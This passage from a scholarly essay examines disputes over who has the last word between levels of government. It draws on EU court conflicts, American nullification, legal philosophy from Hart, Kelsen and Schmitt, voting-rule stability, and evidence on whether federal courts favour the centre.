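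Another complaint is that pluralism leaves less open than its supporters claim. Alexander Somek, an Austrian legal theorist, argues that if a national judge can defy EU law and the state only has to pay damages, national law has won. Poiares Maduro replies that damages enforce an obligation and are not a price for ignoring it, and that states also pay damages when they break their own constitutions. Loughlin (2014), in *Constitutional pluralism*, asks whether the term is an oxymoron. Kelemen and Pech cite him as one of several critics of the EU Court who agree that some judicial authority must have the final say when laws conflict.

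That seems too strong. Someone has to decide each case, but it need not be the same body every time, and even a recognised umpire's rulings may not be carried out. Poiares Maduro notes that Italian politicians failed for years to implement rulings by their own constitutional court on media pluralism. It is more useful to ask how much damage follows when two courts, or two governments, both refuse to give way.

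### South Carolina against the Union

Kelemen and Pech compare constitutional pluralism with nullification, which American segregationists revived in the twentieth century. South Carolina is the only state that seriously tried Calhoun's scheme. In July 1832 Congress lowered the tariff but kept it protective. That November a state convention voted 136 to 26 to declare the tariffs of 1828 and 1832 void there from 1 February 1833. The convention banned appeals to the US Supreme Court over them, required state officials and jurors to swear to uphold its decision, and threatened secession if the federal government used force.

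The federal government depended on customs duties for most of its revenue, while South Carolina's leaders feared that a Congress able to impose the tariff could one day act against slavery. In December President Andrew Jackson declared nullification incompatible with the existence of the Union and said that disunion by armed force was treason. He reinforced the federal forts in Charleston harbour, while the state recruited volunteers. Most other southern states also disliked the tariff, but none joined South Carolina.

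Both sides then backed down. In January the leaders in Charleston postponed enforcement while Congress looked for a compromise. On 2 March 1833 Jackson signed one law that let him use force to collect the duties and another that would reduce them in stages over nine years to at most 20 per cent. The convention withdrew its ordinance against the tariffs, so Jackson no longer needed the law on the use of force. The convention then nullified that law.

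Pluralists could cite the compromise of 1833 as a success, because the two sides settled on a tariff without agreeing on who had the last word, and no court ruled on it. But armed men had stood ready on both sides. South Carolina, which had threatened to secede during the tariff dispute, did so over slavery in December 1860, and this time other states followed. Secession is a different claim from nullification, and the compromise did not cause the Civil War, but it had left unsettled how far a state could go in judging the Union's powers for itself.

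Opponents of slavery in the North also used the idea. In the 1850s Wisconsin's supreme court declared the federal Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional and freed Sherman Booth, an editor who had helped a man escape from slavery. The US Supreme Court reversed those rulings in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859), and Wisconsin's legislature responded with resolutions modelled on Kentucky's of 1798. State resistance can therefore protect people from an unjust union, though unjust states can also use it to protect themselves. Flynn similarly worries that national courts that had lost the right to refuse could do little if the European Union turned authoritarian.

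### Pensions and severance pay

The Czech dispute in *Holubec* was much smaller. When Czechoslovakia broke up at the end of 1992, the two new states agreed that each would pay the pensions of people whose employer had its seat there. Some Czechs had worked for Slovak employers and received lower Slovak pensions. The Czech Constitutional Court held that the Czech state must top these up, but only for Czech citizens living in the country. The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed, and the dispute between the two courts lasted for years.

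The administrative judges eventually asked the EU Court for help. In *Landtová* (2011) it held that the rule discriminated by nationality. The Constitutional Court had sent the EU Court a letter defending its case law, but the EU Court disregarded it because the Constitutional Court was not a party. In January 2012 the Constitutional Court declared *Landtová* ultra vires. It argued mainly that the EU's rules for people who work abroad could not apply to years worked in what had then been a single country. It also complained that the EU Court had denied it a fair hearing. Flynn finds this complaint almost comical and thinks the Constitutional Court's ruling had nothing to do with policing the Union's powers.

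The dispute was over supplements for a limited group of pensioners, and neither court yielded. The administrative judges made another reference, asking the EU Court whether they had to obey their Constitutional Court. It lapsed in 2013 when the case behind it ended, so the EU Court never answered. According to Flynn, the ruling has done little harm. It also shows how a dispute between two levels can start within one of them, when the weaker side seeks outside help.

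In *Ajos* the Danish Supreme Court tried harder to avoid a conflict with the EU Court. It hinted in its reference that the firm should not have to pay, because it had relied on Danish law in good faith, and that the employee could instead claim compensation from the Danish state for failing to bring its law into line with EU law. The EU Court rejected this in a few lines, which Flynn considers badly reasoned. The Danish judges then voted eight to one not to follow the ruling.

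Here too, neither court yielded. The Danish parliament had already removed the discriminatory exception from the statute in 2015, so the immediate stakes were one employee's severance pay and similar claims from earlier years. The Commission did not take Denmark to court over the ruling.

It is hard to show that either refusal spread. Riedl lists Germany and Poland among the countries whose courts later refused to apply EU judgments, and a court that wants to refuse can now point to earlier examples. But the German court had claimed the power to refuse in 1993, long before *Holubec*, and the Polish Tribunal was serving its government. Hungary's ruling on constitutional identity came the day before *Ajos*, so it cannot have copied that decision. The Hungarian judges did copy a respectable vocabulary, citing rulings from across Europe that, in Flynn's view, they had made little effort to understand.

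### A game between two courts

A simple game helps to explain why national courts might refuse to yield over severance pay but hold back when the euro is at stake. Suppose that a national court and the EU Court disagree, and each must choose to yield or insist without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs in the table are illustrative, with the national court's listed first in each pair.

| | EU Court yields | EU Court insists |
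|---|---|---|
| National court yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| National court insists | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each court does best, with a payoff of 3, when it insists and the other yields. Both do worst, with a payoff of 0, when both insist. If both yield, each gets 2, and a court that yields while the other insists gets 1. If the rival insists with probability *p*, yielding brings a court 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*, on average, and insisting brings 3(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one half. If each court insists half the time, neither can do better by changing its odds, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. Both then insist in a quarter of cases.

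If a collision gives each court a payoff of −6 instead of 0, insisting brings 3(1 − *p*) − 6*p*. This equals the payoff from yielding, 2 − *p*, when *p* is one eighth. The courts then collide in one case in sixty-four, and their average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.875, because the fear of a worse collision makes both more careful. On this view, minor collisions such as *Ajos* should be more common than disastrous ones. But if a collision could mean civil war, even one in sixty-four might be far too many.

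The game has two other equilibria, in which one court always insists and the other always yields. The courts then never collide, and their payoffs of 3 and 1 average 2, which is better than either mixed equilibrium. This supports Kelemen and Pech's case for a settled hierarchy, but it is no reason to prefer the EU Court at the top.

Mutual restraint also gives an average of 2, shared equally, but it is not stable in a single dispute, because a court that expects its rival to yield can get 3 by insisting. Repeated dealings may solve this. Suppose a court that breaks the truce must yield in every later dispute. It gains 1 once and loses 1 each time afterwards, so breaking the truce brings no net gain if, after every dispute, the chance of another is at least a half. The EU Court and the German constitutional court have been dealing with each other for more than fifty years, which helps explain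 why they have collided so rarely.

The game leaves out a good deal. Its probabilities represent each court's uncertainty about the other, not judges deciding at random. Real courts also move in turn, since the EU Court answers a reference before the national court decides whether to obey. Many rulings fall between yielding and insisting, as the EU Court's second *Taricco* judgment did. Governments and parliaments may step in, and the payoffs exclude the harm a collision does to the pensioner or the employee.

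The game's most serious omission is that some courts may want a collision. Suppose that a captured court gets 2 from a collision because its government gains votes from a quarrel with Brussels. It then does better to insist, whatever the EU Court does. The EU Court, facing a certain collision, would do best to yield and take 1 instead of 0. Yet it did not yield to Poland's Tribunal, probably because it expected that courts in other countries were watching and that yielding once would harm it more in later disputes than the game allows for.

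## Whether the regress of deciders can be stopped

Constitutional pluralists can live with two claims to the last word. Everyone else has to name an umpire, and the losing side can ask who gave that umpire the power to rule. Virginia's judges asked this about the US Supreme Court, and German judges have asked it about the EU Court. If the answer is some further court, the loser can ask the same question about that one. Philosophers call a series of this kind a regress, and it supports a surprising argument:

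1. A ruling settles a dispute over competence only if whoever made it had the competence to make it.
2. The losing side can always dispute that competence.
3. A disputed competence counts for nothing until a competent decider confirms it.
4. Nobody can confirm their own competence, either directly or through a decider who depends on them.
5. A chain of confirmations that never ends confirms nothing.
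6. So if the losing side keeps objecting, no ruling can settle a dispute over competence.

Rulings do settle such disputes, so at least one premise must be false. The second premise is hard to deny, because people can dispute anything. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have argued against all the others.

### Hart and the practice of officials

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a disputed competence can have legal force before anyone confirms it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he traced the authority of a local by-law. A county council may make by-laws because a minister's order allows it, the minister may issue the order because a statute allows it, and the statute is law because Parliament passed it. No further enactment explains why Parliament's statutes are law. Judges and other officials treat them as law and expect one another to do the same.

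Hart's "rule of recognition" is the test that officials use to identify law. *In Defense of Hart* explains that he thought even a very simple version turns a loose set of rules into a unified system, because it gives officials an authoritative mark for recognising a rule as law. The rule of recognition exists for as long as officials use it and is itself neither valid nor invalid, so the chain of authority ends in a fact about their behaviour.

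Hart also distinguished a final decision from an infallible one. In a game with an official scorer, the players cannot overturn the scorer's count, but the scorer still has to apply the scoring rules and may get them wrong. He contrasted this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that Hart never denied that judges have some discretion, and that he later wrote that they make law in a limited way where the existing law is incomplete. He claimed that this falls well short of scorer's discretion.

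On this view, a court can have the last word on its own powers and still be wrong about them. Critics of the EU Court sometimes overlook this and argue as if the last word would give it any power it liked. The distinction between a final ruling and a correct one helps a losing state less in practice, because the state must still obey the mistaken ruling until someone changes the law.

In *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, Kristan objects that Hart's distinction leads to a contradiction. If officials must carry out a final ruling that misapplies the law, it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. The natural reply is that the law gives different people different duties, so the judge must apply the rule properly and the bailiff must enforce what the judge orders. Kristan tests three ways of removing the contradiction and concludes that none supports Hart's distinction.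 For disputes between levels, though, the natural reply seems good enough, because a government can carry out a ruling while maintaining that the court misread the treaty.

A more serious difficulty for Hart is that officials may disagree about whose rulings to follow. In *Ajos*, the Danish Supreme Court refused to follow the EU Court. Danish courts then had that refusal as a precedent, while the EU's institutions continued to treat the EU Court as the only judge of the Union's powers. A Danish judge cannot work out which practice to join from a description of the two.

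Hart knew that practice could be unsettled on basic questions, and he thought that courts which answer a new one may win acceptance for their authority only afterwards. This fairly describes how primacy developed after *Costa*, since national courts came to apply EU law over ordinary national statutes. But many of them never accepted that the EU Court alone may set the limits of the Union's powers, so there is no common practice on that point to end the regress.

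### Kelsen's court and Schmitt's president

New Rambler Review's *Guarding the Guardians* observes that constitutions are only words on paper and need people to enforce them. In Germany's Weimar Republic, the lawyers Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt argued about who those people should be. Kelsen, who had helped to draft Austria's 1920 constitution, wanted a court that could annul unconstitutional laws. Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, preferred the elected president. Schmitt set out his case in a 1931 book, and Kelsen answered it with a long review.

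Kelsen saw law as a hierarchy in which every decision draws its authority from a rule above it. According to Vinx, in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, Kelsen thought a legislature applies the constitution much as a judge applies a statute, but with more freedom. Nobody objects when a higher court reviews a trial judge's decisions, so Kelsen saw no reason to exempt legislatures from review. He argued that a federation has a special need for a constitutional court because its central and local governments are independent of each other and need an impartial body to settle conflicts over competence.

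This shows that someone should check the legislature. But the court applies the constitution too, so by the same reasoning someone should check the court. Kelsen thought the hierarchy had to end somewhere. He held that lawyers who treat a constitution as binding presuppose a basic norm, which nobody enacts, that people should obey it. Like Hart, he therefore denied that every competence needs confirmation, but he ended the chain in an assumption, whereas Hart ended it in a practice. The assumption does not help much when two levels start from different founding texts, because lawyers at each level can presuppose a basic norm for their own text.

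Schmitt rejected the premise that only someone with legal competence can settle a dispute over competence. He thought a constitution rests on a political decision by the people, and that this decision needs no legal authority. He believed Germans had made such a decision in the revolution of 1918, when they chose a democratic republic, a federal state and the rule of law. In his view, parliament could not undo that choice, even by the majority required to amend the constitution.

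Vinx, in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, sets out Schmitt's argument against making a constitutional court the guardian of the constitution. If a law obviously breaks the text of the constitution, any court may refuse to apply it, so a special court is unnecessary. If the breach is open to reasonable dispute, a court that rules on it makes a political choice that belongs to the people. Schmitt thought the president could speak for the people because they had elected him directly.

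The argument works equally well against the president. If people disagree about what they decided in 1918, someone has to say what the decision was, and opponents can dispute a president's account of it as easily as a court's. Vinx adds that Schmitt is inconsistent about rights, since Schmitt objects to an all-powerful parliament because it may violate them but lets the president set them aside to protect the political order.

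A dispute over competence tested both proposals a year later. Otto Braun, a social democrat, led the government of Prussia, the largest German state. On 20 July 1932 the chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree from President Paul von Hindenburg to remove that government and take over its powers. The decree's stated grounds were public order, after deadly street fighting in the Prussian town of Altona, and alleged but unspecified breaches of Prussia's duties to the Reich, the German federation.

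Prussia, supported by several other states, took the case to a special tribunal for conflicts between the Reich and the states. Schmitt was one of the Reich's lawyers. In October the tribunal found that Prussia had not breached its duties and that the Reich could not permanently remove its ministers or take over all its powers. But it let the Reich keep control of the Prussian administration for the time being, to protect public security. Vinx reports that Kelsen thought the tribunal had let stand a decree that it seemed to consider unconstitutional, out of deference to the president, who was responsible for executing its judgments. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over as commissioner for Prussia.

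The case is strong evidence against Schmitt's proposal, because the president was a party to the dispute and his decree threatened the federal state that, on Schmitt's own account, the people had chosen. But it is a problem for Kelsen too. He could fairly say that a proper constitutional court would have ruled more clearly, but that court would also have needed someone to enforce its ruling against the president. Kelsen had already seen how a government can change who sits on a court, because he lost his seat on Austria's constitutional court after a constitutional reform in 1929.

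### A rule that authorises its own amendment

Kelsen and Schmitt both looked for authority outside the disputed power. A constitution might instead contain a rule for changing any of its rules, including that one. In 1969 the Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that such a rule is logically impossible. If he was right, this would support the premise that nobody can confirm their own competence.

Suber restates the puzzle as an inference in *Self-Application*. Suppose a constitution makes an amendment valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it, and three quarters then ratify a clause lowering the requirement to two thirds. The new clause is valid because it met the old requirement. But an amendment ratified by 70 per cent of the states would be valid under the new clause and invalid under the old one. The conclusion therefore contradicts the premise, which cannot happen in a valid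 argument from consistent premises.

The usual reply is that the two clauses apply at different times. Suber thinks this is not enough, because the new clause gets its authority from the old one, so the old one has to stay in the argument. He may dismiss the reply too quickly, since the contradiction disappears if lawyers read the old clause as governing amendments only until a valid amendment replaces it. Ross's own solution was similar, but he put the condition into a separate, unwritten norm, which requires people to obey the amending authority until it names a successor. Nobody can amend that norm, so Ross, like Kelsen, ended the chain in a rule that no one had enacted.

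Ross also claimed that a rule cannot meaningfully refer to itself. Hart answered that an amendment clause has a clear meaning because it also refers to the rest of the constitution, and Suber agrees with Hart.

American lawyers have ignored the puzzle. Suber counts forty-seven states that have amended their own amendment clauses, and he found no court that had struck down such a change. He concludes that the paradox is real but makes no legal difference, because law is whatever people accept as law, which brings the argument back to Hart. These amendments show that a body can lawfully change the source of its own power when officials accept the change, but not what should happen when another level of government objects.

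Hart also distinguished a parliament with "continuing" power, which can make any law except one that permanently limits its own power, from one with "self-embracing" power, which can limit itself permanently. If the Danish parliament's power is continuing, it could not have irrevocably given the EU Court the last word, whatever the treaties provide. A lawyer would have to determine which kind of power it has by looking at what Danish officials accept, and an EU official might not regard their view as conclusive.

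### Why including everyone affected is not enough

A standard for choosing the right level does not stop the regress, because someone still has to apply it. Some answers to the boundary problem, the difficulty that a vote cannot settle who may vote, provide such a standard. For example, if everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, the right level is the one that includes them all.

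Suppose a town wants to dam its river. Farmers forty miles downstream say they will lose water, and the town's engineers deny it. The farmers belong in the electorate only if they are right, so someone must decide whether they are right before the vote. The town would be judging its own case, but if the region decides instead, the town can ask why the region has that power. Another popular answer is to include everyone whom a decision legally binds, but this leads to the same problem when people disagree about whom it binds.

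Goodin's version of the principle avoids the argument about water by including almost everyone in the world. That settles who may vote, but leaves open whether a bare majority is enough and whether people should vote as individuals or as countries. Someone also has to write the question and count the votes. These choices can decide the outcome, so even a worldwide electorate would need a rule for making them.

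### Voting rules that survive their own use

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) take the voters as given and ask which voting rule those voters would keep. They let voters use each rule to decide whether to replace it, and so reject the premise that nobody can confirm their own competence, as did the states that amended their own amendment clauses.

A rule in their model is a quota *s*, and a change passes when at least *s* voters support it. A quota is self-stable if, for every rival quota, fewer than *s* voters prefer the rival. No proposal to replace the quota can then pass under the quota itself.

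The voters choose a quota before they know which changes will come up. Each voter has some probability of supporting a future change and wants their side to win. People who are more likely to support change tend to want a lower quota. Under these assumptions, preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter has a favourite quota and likes other quotas less the further they are from it in either direction.

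Suppose that five voters have single-peaked preferences and that their favourite quotas are 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 (these numbers are not from the paper). If the quota is 3, the voters who favour 4, 5 and 5 all prefer 4 to 3, and their three votes are enough to raise it to 4. If the quota is 4, two voters want it lower and two want it higher, but neither pair has the four votes needed to change it. The table shows what happens to each quota.

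| Quota in force | Rival | Voters who prefer the rival | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Replaced |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Replaced |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Replaced |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | 2 in each case | 4 | Survives |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Survives |

Unanimity survives even though three of the five voters would prefer a quota of 4. If the same group started with a quota of 3, it could move to 4 and stay there, but it can never change a quota of 5. A rule may therefore survive more because the group started with it than because members want it, so its survival does not prove that it is legitimate.

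The EU's requirement that every member consent to a treaty amendment has this kind of stability, because a single state that is satisfied with the requirement can keep it in place. Barberà and Jackson mention a clause in the EU's draft constitution that would have let national leaders replace unanimity with majority voting in particular areas, but only if they agreed unanimously.

The paper's examples show that a group can have several self-stable quotas or none. In a group of sixteen, five members nearly always oppose change and eleven nearly always support it. Quotas of 6, 12, 13 and 14 are all self-stable, but a simple majority of nine is not. In a group of five, three members want a quota of 2, one wants 3 and one wants 4, and no quota is stable. Two votes are enough to raise the quota from 2 to 3, and three are enough to lower it again, so the group could alternate between the two for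 ever.

A separate rule for amendments can prevent this. Barberà and Jackson prove that a simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing that majority, is stable in every group. They acknowledge in a footnote that one could add a rule for changing the amendment rule, and so on, and they end the series by using the same amendment rule at every higher stage.

An amendment rule that is too easy to satisfy causes the opposite problem. California used to require a two-thirds vote for school bonds but let a simple majority of voters change that requirement. In 2000 voters lowered it to 55 per cent, with 53.4 per cent in favour, which would have been too little to approve a school bond under either the old threshold or the new one.

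In 2000, the economist Semih Koray set a harder test, which a rule passes if people using it to choose among rules would choose that same rule. He found that only dictatorships pass when preferences can vary widely enough. A dictator can always choose dictatorship, but that isn't evidence of a right to rule.

Barberà and Jackson also assume a fixed set of voters with equal votes. Danish voters and the voters of the whole EU might each have a stable rule for deciding who controls pensions. If the two electorates gave opposite answers, the stability of their rules would not settle which electorate should prevail.

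### Uncertainty that shrinks at every level

The economist Philip Trammell rejects the premise that an endless chain confirms nothing. He studies a person who is unsure how to decide under uncertainty. She could consult a theory of how to choose between theories, but she may be unsure of that theory too, and so on without end. Trammell shows that her judgments can still settle on a definite answer.

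In one of his examples, a gamble is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and a safe option is certain to be worth 1/3. A person gives equal weight to two theories. Under the first, the gamble is worth its average outcome, 1/2. Under the second, more cautious theory, it is worth the midpoint between the average and the worst outcome, 1/4. Since she does not know which valuation is right, she applies both theories to the disagreement between them. The first theory now gives 3/8, the average of the two valuations, and the second gives 5/16. At the next level they give 11/32 and 21/64. The gap between the two figures shrinks to a quarter of its size each time, and both approach 1/3.

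The gamble is therefore exactly as good as the safe option, although she never becomes certain of either theory. If she had stopped after any finite number of levels, the first theory would still have favoured the gamble and the second the safe option. The answer is a fixed point because applying the theories to it again changes nothing.

Trammell proves that such judgments converge if several conditions hold:

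- The person considers a finite number of theories, each of which gives an answer in every case.
- She can measure all values on a single numerical scale.
- Small changes in the values that she feeds into a theory make only small changes in its answer.
- She uses the same theories, with the same weights, at every level.
- When she is unsure which of several values is right, she settles on one strictly between the highest and the lowest.

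A second proof drops the conditions about small changes and using the same theories at every level, but the person may have to continue past infinitely many levels to get an answer.

The argument depends mainly on the requirement to settle between the extremes, which some theories violate. Suppose a gamble has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. A person is 99 per cent confident in averaging and 1 per cent confident in a theory that counts only the worst outcome. Because the second theory always gives zero, each new level lowers the average by another 1 per cent. After 917 levels, the gamble looks worse than a safe option worth only 0.0001. If she also gives some weight to a theory that counts only the best outcome, the range of values never narrows.

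Trammell accepts that people may be uncertain about his conditions too, and anyone who doubts them faces a new question about how to decide. Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative regress*, argues that the regress forces philosophers to accept at least one norm that applies to everyone, whatever they believe. If so, convergence alone cannot stop the regress, which also requires a norm that holds without further confirmation.

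Two confident courts are also very different from one uncertain person. Judges who gave each other's readings of a treaty some weight might move closer together, as the EU Court and Italy's Constitutional Court partly did over *Taricco*. But a court that gives the other side's claim no weight behaves like the theory that counts only the worst outcome. In the Polish case, the EU Court gave no weight to the idea that national courts might set the limits of EU power. Many disputes over competence also require a yes or no, which leaves little room for compromise.

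### What would count against each stopping point

Each answer ends the regress in something different, and different facts would count against it.

| Where the chain stops | Main example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A social fact | Hart's rule of recognition | Officials follow different umpires |
| An assumption | Kelsen's basic norm | Each level assumes the authority of its own constitution |
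| A political decision | Schmitt's choice by the people | People disagree about what they chose or who may speak for them |
| Stability | Barberà and Jackson's quotas | No rule survives, or people dispute who may vote |
| Convergence | Trammell's fixed points | One side gives the other's view no weight |

Hart's answer best explains how disputes over competence have ended. The German dispute over bond purchases stopped once German institutions accepted the ECB's explanation, although the two courts never agreed on who had the last word. But officials can accept an umpire out of fear or habit, so their acceptance does not show that they chose well. Hart's answer also gives little guidance to the founders of a new union, whose officials have no established practice yet. The founders could at least check whether a proposed rule would survive its own use, and ask both levels to agree on an umpire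 before either knows which disputes will arise.

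## Whether central umpires favour the centre

Founders who want both levels to agree on an umpire need to know how umpires tend to behave. The most common choice is a supreme court that the central government appoints and pays. Critics have long predicted that such a court will enlarge the centre's powers. Central governments have gained power in many federations for various reasons, so the critics have to show that these governments gained more than they would have under an umpire with no ties to the centre.

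In 1788, before the US Supreme Court existed, an opponent of the Constitution writing as "Brutus" (probably Robert Yates, a New York judge) predicted that the court would favour the federal government. He argued that the Constitution described federal powers in vague terms that judges could read broadly, and that judges would want to do so because their own jurisdiction would grow with those powers (Aroney and Kincaid, 2017, *Courts in Federal Countries*).

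Later writers have added other mechanisms. Peter Russell, a Canadian political scientist, points out in his foreword to the book that the judges usually live in the capital and mix with the politicians who helped to appoint them. People who believe in strong central institutions may also be keener to work in one. A central government could also gain from choosing its cases, since it goes to court often and can wait for a dispute that suits it. Where the constitution is hard to amend, a ruling for the centre tends to last.

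The main rival explanation is that economies became more integrated. When a factory sells goods across a whole country, a strike there affects people in other states, so an unbiased judge might uphold a federal law that an equally unbiased one would have rejected a century earlier. Switzerland gives this explanation some support, because it centralised without needing favourable court rulings. Its courts cannot strike down federal statutes, and Aroney and Kincaid report that constitutional change and the uniform codes of civil and criminal procedure introduced in 2011 have moved power towards the centre.

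### Eleven courts, sorted twice

Aroney and Kincaid asked specialists to describe the highest courts of thirteen federations using a common template. Eleven of these courts can strike down federal laws, and the editors conclude that nine of the eleven lean towards the centre. No contributor described a court that regularly favoured the states. Popelier (2017) classified the same eleven courts in *Federalism Disputes and the Behavior of Courts*, drawing on many of the same chapters, and counted only six as centralist.

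| Courts | Aroney and Kincaid | Popelier |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Brazil, Mexico, United States | Clearly centralist | Centralist |
| Nigeria | Clearly centralist | Not centralist |
| India, South Africa | Mixed, leaning to the centre | Centralist |
| Canada, Spain | Mixed, leaning to the centre | Not centralist |
| Belgium, Germany | Balanced | Not centralist |

The three disagreements come from judgement calls. The leading specialist on Nigeria, for example, called its court balanced in one article and more centralist in a later one. How centralist a court looks also depends heavily on the baseline. The American court has helped to centralise a country that began with a weak centre, but the United States still ranks ninth on the World Bank decentralisation index that both studies use.

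Aroney and Kincaid see a link between how judges are appointed and whether a court favours the centre. In Germany the upper house, which represents the state governments, elects half of the constitutional court's judges, and Belgium divides its court equally between language groups. Both courts are balanced. In Australia the federal government chooses the judges with only nominal consultation of the states, and more than three quarters of the judges have come from the two largest states.

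Popelier tested this link along with four other explanations and found conclusive evidence for none. In four of the eleven countries, the states have no part in choosing the judges and no guaranteed representation on the court. Three of those four courts, all but Spain's, are centralist. This is weak evidence of a link, because six of the eleven courts are centralist, and four courts picked at random would include at least three centralist ones about 35 per cent of the time.

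The type of federation may matter more. Four of the five courts that Popelier classes as not centralist are in countries with several national groups, where the centre handed powers down to regions. A court in such a country may fear that a harsh ruling will encourage secession. But India and South Africa also fit this description, and their courts are centralist. Chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 18 per cent of the time. Popelier presents the work as a pilot study, and its eleven cases are too few for firm conclusions.

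### Independent judges and central spending

In *The Breakdown of the Rule of Law in the Euro-Crisis*, Vaubel (2014) extends the charge of self-interest to the institutions of the European Union. He had earlier compared up to 42 countries, measuring centralisation by the central government's share of all public spending. That share was significantly larger where the highest judges were independent of the central government and parliament, and where the constitution was hard to amend. He concluded that judges have their own interest in centralisation, that people who favour it are more likely to become judges, or both. For the EU, he recommended appointing judges with experience on the highest national courts and adding a separate court for subsidiarity.

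Vaubel found more centralisation where judges were independent. This counts against the view that judges centralise to please the politicians who appointed them, since independent judges would then be expected to centralise less. The finding fits Brutus's argument about self-interest better than Russell's about life in the capital.

The evidence is indirect, though. Only fourteen of the countries reported any spending by provincial governments, so most had no provinces whose powers a court could have narrowed. Courts also rarely decide who pays for pensions or hospitals, which make up much of public spending. Causation may also run the other way, since a strong centre may be better able to support independent courts.

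Researchers who study the EU Court have more direct data. When a national judge refers a question to the Court, any member government may file its views, so researchers can see which side it takes. The political scientists Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla reported in 2008 that the Court was more likely to side with a government when others backed it. Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell objected that governments can seldom agree to overrule the Court, so the Court has little reason to fear them. In 2016 Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin found that the Court paid more attention to governments when a majority of them could change the law than when all had to agree.

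These studies suggest that the Court is not simply an agent of the Union's other institutions. But they do not show whether it is biased, because a court can respond to governments from case to case and still favour the Union on average.

### When a court can restrain the centre

Bednar, Eskridge and Ferejohn (1999), in *A Political Theory of Federalism*, ask what a court can do rather than what its judges want. They start from the premise that both levels of government are tempted to cheat. A central government gains by taking over the states' powers or making the states pay for its programmes, and each state gains by pushing costs onto its neighbours. If the members expect cheating, they will protect themselves or leave. A federation therefore lasts only if both the centre and the states are restrained.

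An independent court can restrain the states, because the centre has good reason to back it. Bednar and colleagues doubt that a court can restrain the centre alone, since it depends on other national institutions. They would first divide power within the central government. If a president and two legislative chambers must all agree, they will find it harder to encroach on the states' powers and to punish a court that blocks them.

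The theory implies that courts will strike down state laws fairly steadily but will challenge the centre mainly when national politicians are divided. The American commerce cases fit this pattern. The Supreme Court largely stopped enforcing limits on Congress's commerce power in 1937, when one party dominated Washington, and resumed in 1995, under a Democratic president and a Republican Congress. The theory also implies that a court will restrain the central government less where a disciplined parliamentary majority runs that government and the same government appoints the court.

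Bednar and colleagues acknowledge that Brutus had a different fear, that nobody could control the national judges at all. If he was right, courts that wanted to protect the states could do so better than the theory allows. Bednar (2001), in *Federalism, Judicial Independence, and the Power of Precedent*, gives judges a larger role, arguing that political safeguards are inadequate and that precedent can itself create power.

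### Canada's two umpires

Canada offers an unusually good comparison because two different courts have had the final say on the same division of powers. Its constitution of 1867 lists the powers of both levels. It gave the federal parliament power over trade and commerce and a general power to make laws for "peace, order, and good government", and it gave the provinces power over "property and civil rights". John A. Macdonald, the first prime minister, expected the centre to dominate. Until 1949, final appeals went to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, whose mostly British judges owed their posts to neither level of Canadian government.

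The Privy Council generally read the federal powers narrowly. In 1925 it struck down a federal law on labour disputes because employment contracts fell under property and civil rights. In January 1937 it struck down Depression-era federal laws on minimum wages, working hours and unemployment insurance. Lord Atkin compared the two lists of powers to the watertight compartments of a ship. Ottawa gained control of unemployment insurance only through a constitutional amendment in 1940, with the consent of every province.

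Less than three months after the Canadian rulings, the US Supreme Court upheld the federal labour law in *Jones & Laughlin*. Both countries had industrial economies and faced the same depression, so economic integration cannot explain the difference. The texts help to explain it, since the American constitution has no list of state powers to set against the federal list. The choice of umpire may have mattered too, but Canada's own Supreme Court had rejected the unemployment insurance law by four votes to two in 1936. Ottawa had appointed all six judges, but they were bound by earlier rulings from London.

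The Supreme Court of Canada has had the final say in disputes over competence since 1949. The federal government chooses its judges and has no duty to consult the provinces, though three of the nine must come from Quebec. By most accounts the court has come to favour the federal government somewhat more, but two recent cases show how much power the provinces retain.

In March 2021 Canada's Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a law that let Ottawa put a price on greenhouse gas emissions in provinces whose own schemes fell below a national minimum. Chief Justice Richard Wagner treated minimum pricing as a matter of national concern. He reasoned that a province that refused to act would harm the others, and that the provinces could not solve this by agreement because any of them could withdraw. Dissenting judges warned that Ottawa could use the idea of minimum national standards to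 legislate in almost any provincial field.

In October 2023 the court considered a law under which the federal government assessed the environmental effects of mines, dams and other large projects. By five votes to two, it found most of the law unconstitutional. Wagner wrote that the law let federal officials block a project for reasons that had little to do with federal responsibilities such as fisheries. Both rulings were formally advisory opinions, but Parliament narrowed the law in 2024.

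Five judges sat in both cases. Two opposed the federal law both times, one supported it both times, and Wagner and Sheilah Martin accepted the first law but rejected most of the second. The lower courts had also divided, with the appeal courts of Saskatchewan and Ontario upholding carbon pricing and Alberta's rejecting it and later the assessment law. The federal government appoints the judges of all these courts, so central appointment evidently leaves them free to disagree.

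### Australia's High Court

Australia fits Brutus's prediction much better. Its High Court opened in 1903 with three judges who had all helped draft the constitution. They held that neither level could regulate the other's agencies, and they read federal powers narrowly to protect the powers the constitution had left to the states. The federal government had appointed these judges too. Their approach lasted until all three had left the court.

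Australia's High Court abandoned the doctrine of reserved state powers in the *Engineers* case of 1920. A union wanted a federal award on pay and conditions to cover 843 employers, some of which belonged to the government of Western Australia. The court held by five votes to one that the award could bind a state as an employer. It said judges should give each federal power the natural meaning of its words, without first reserving any powers for the states.

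Aroney and Kincaid explain why reading federal powers broadly favours the centre. The Australian constitution, like the American one, lists federal powers but not those of the states. A judge who reads each federal power broadly therefore has no listed state power to weigh against it. State powers were left unlisted so that the states would keep everything else, but this choice can work against them.

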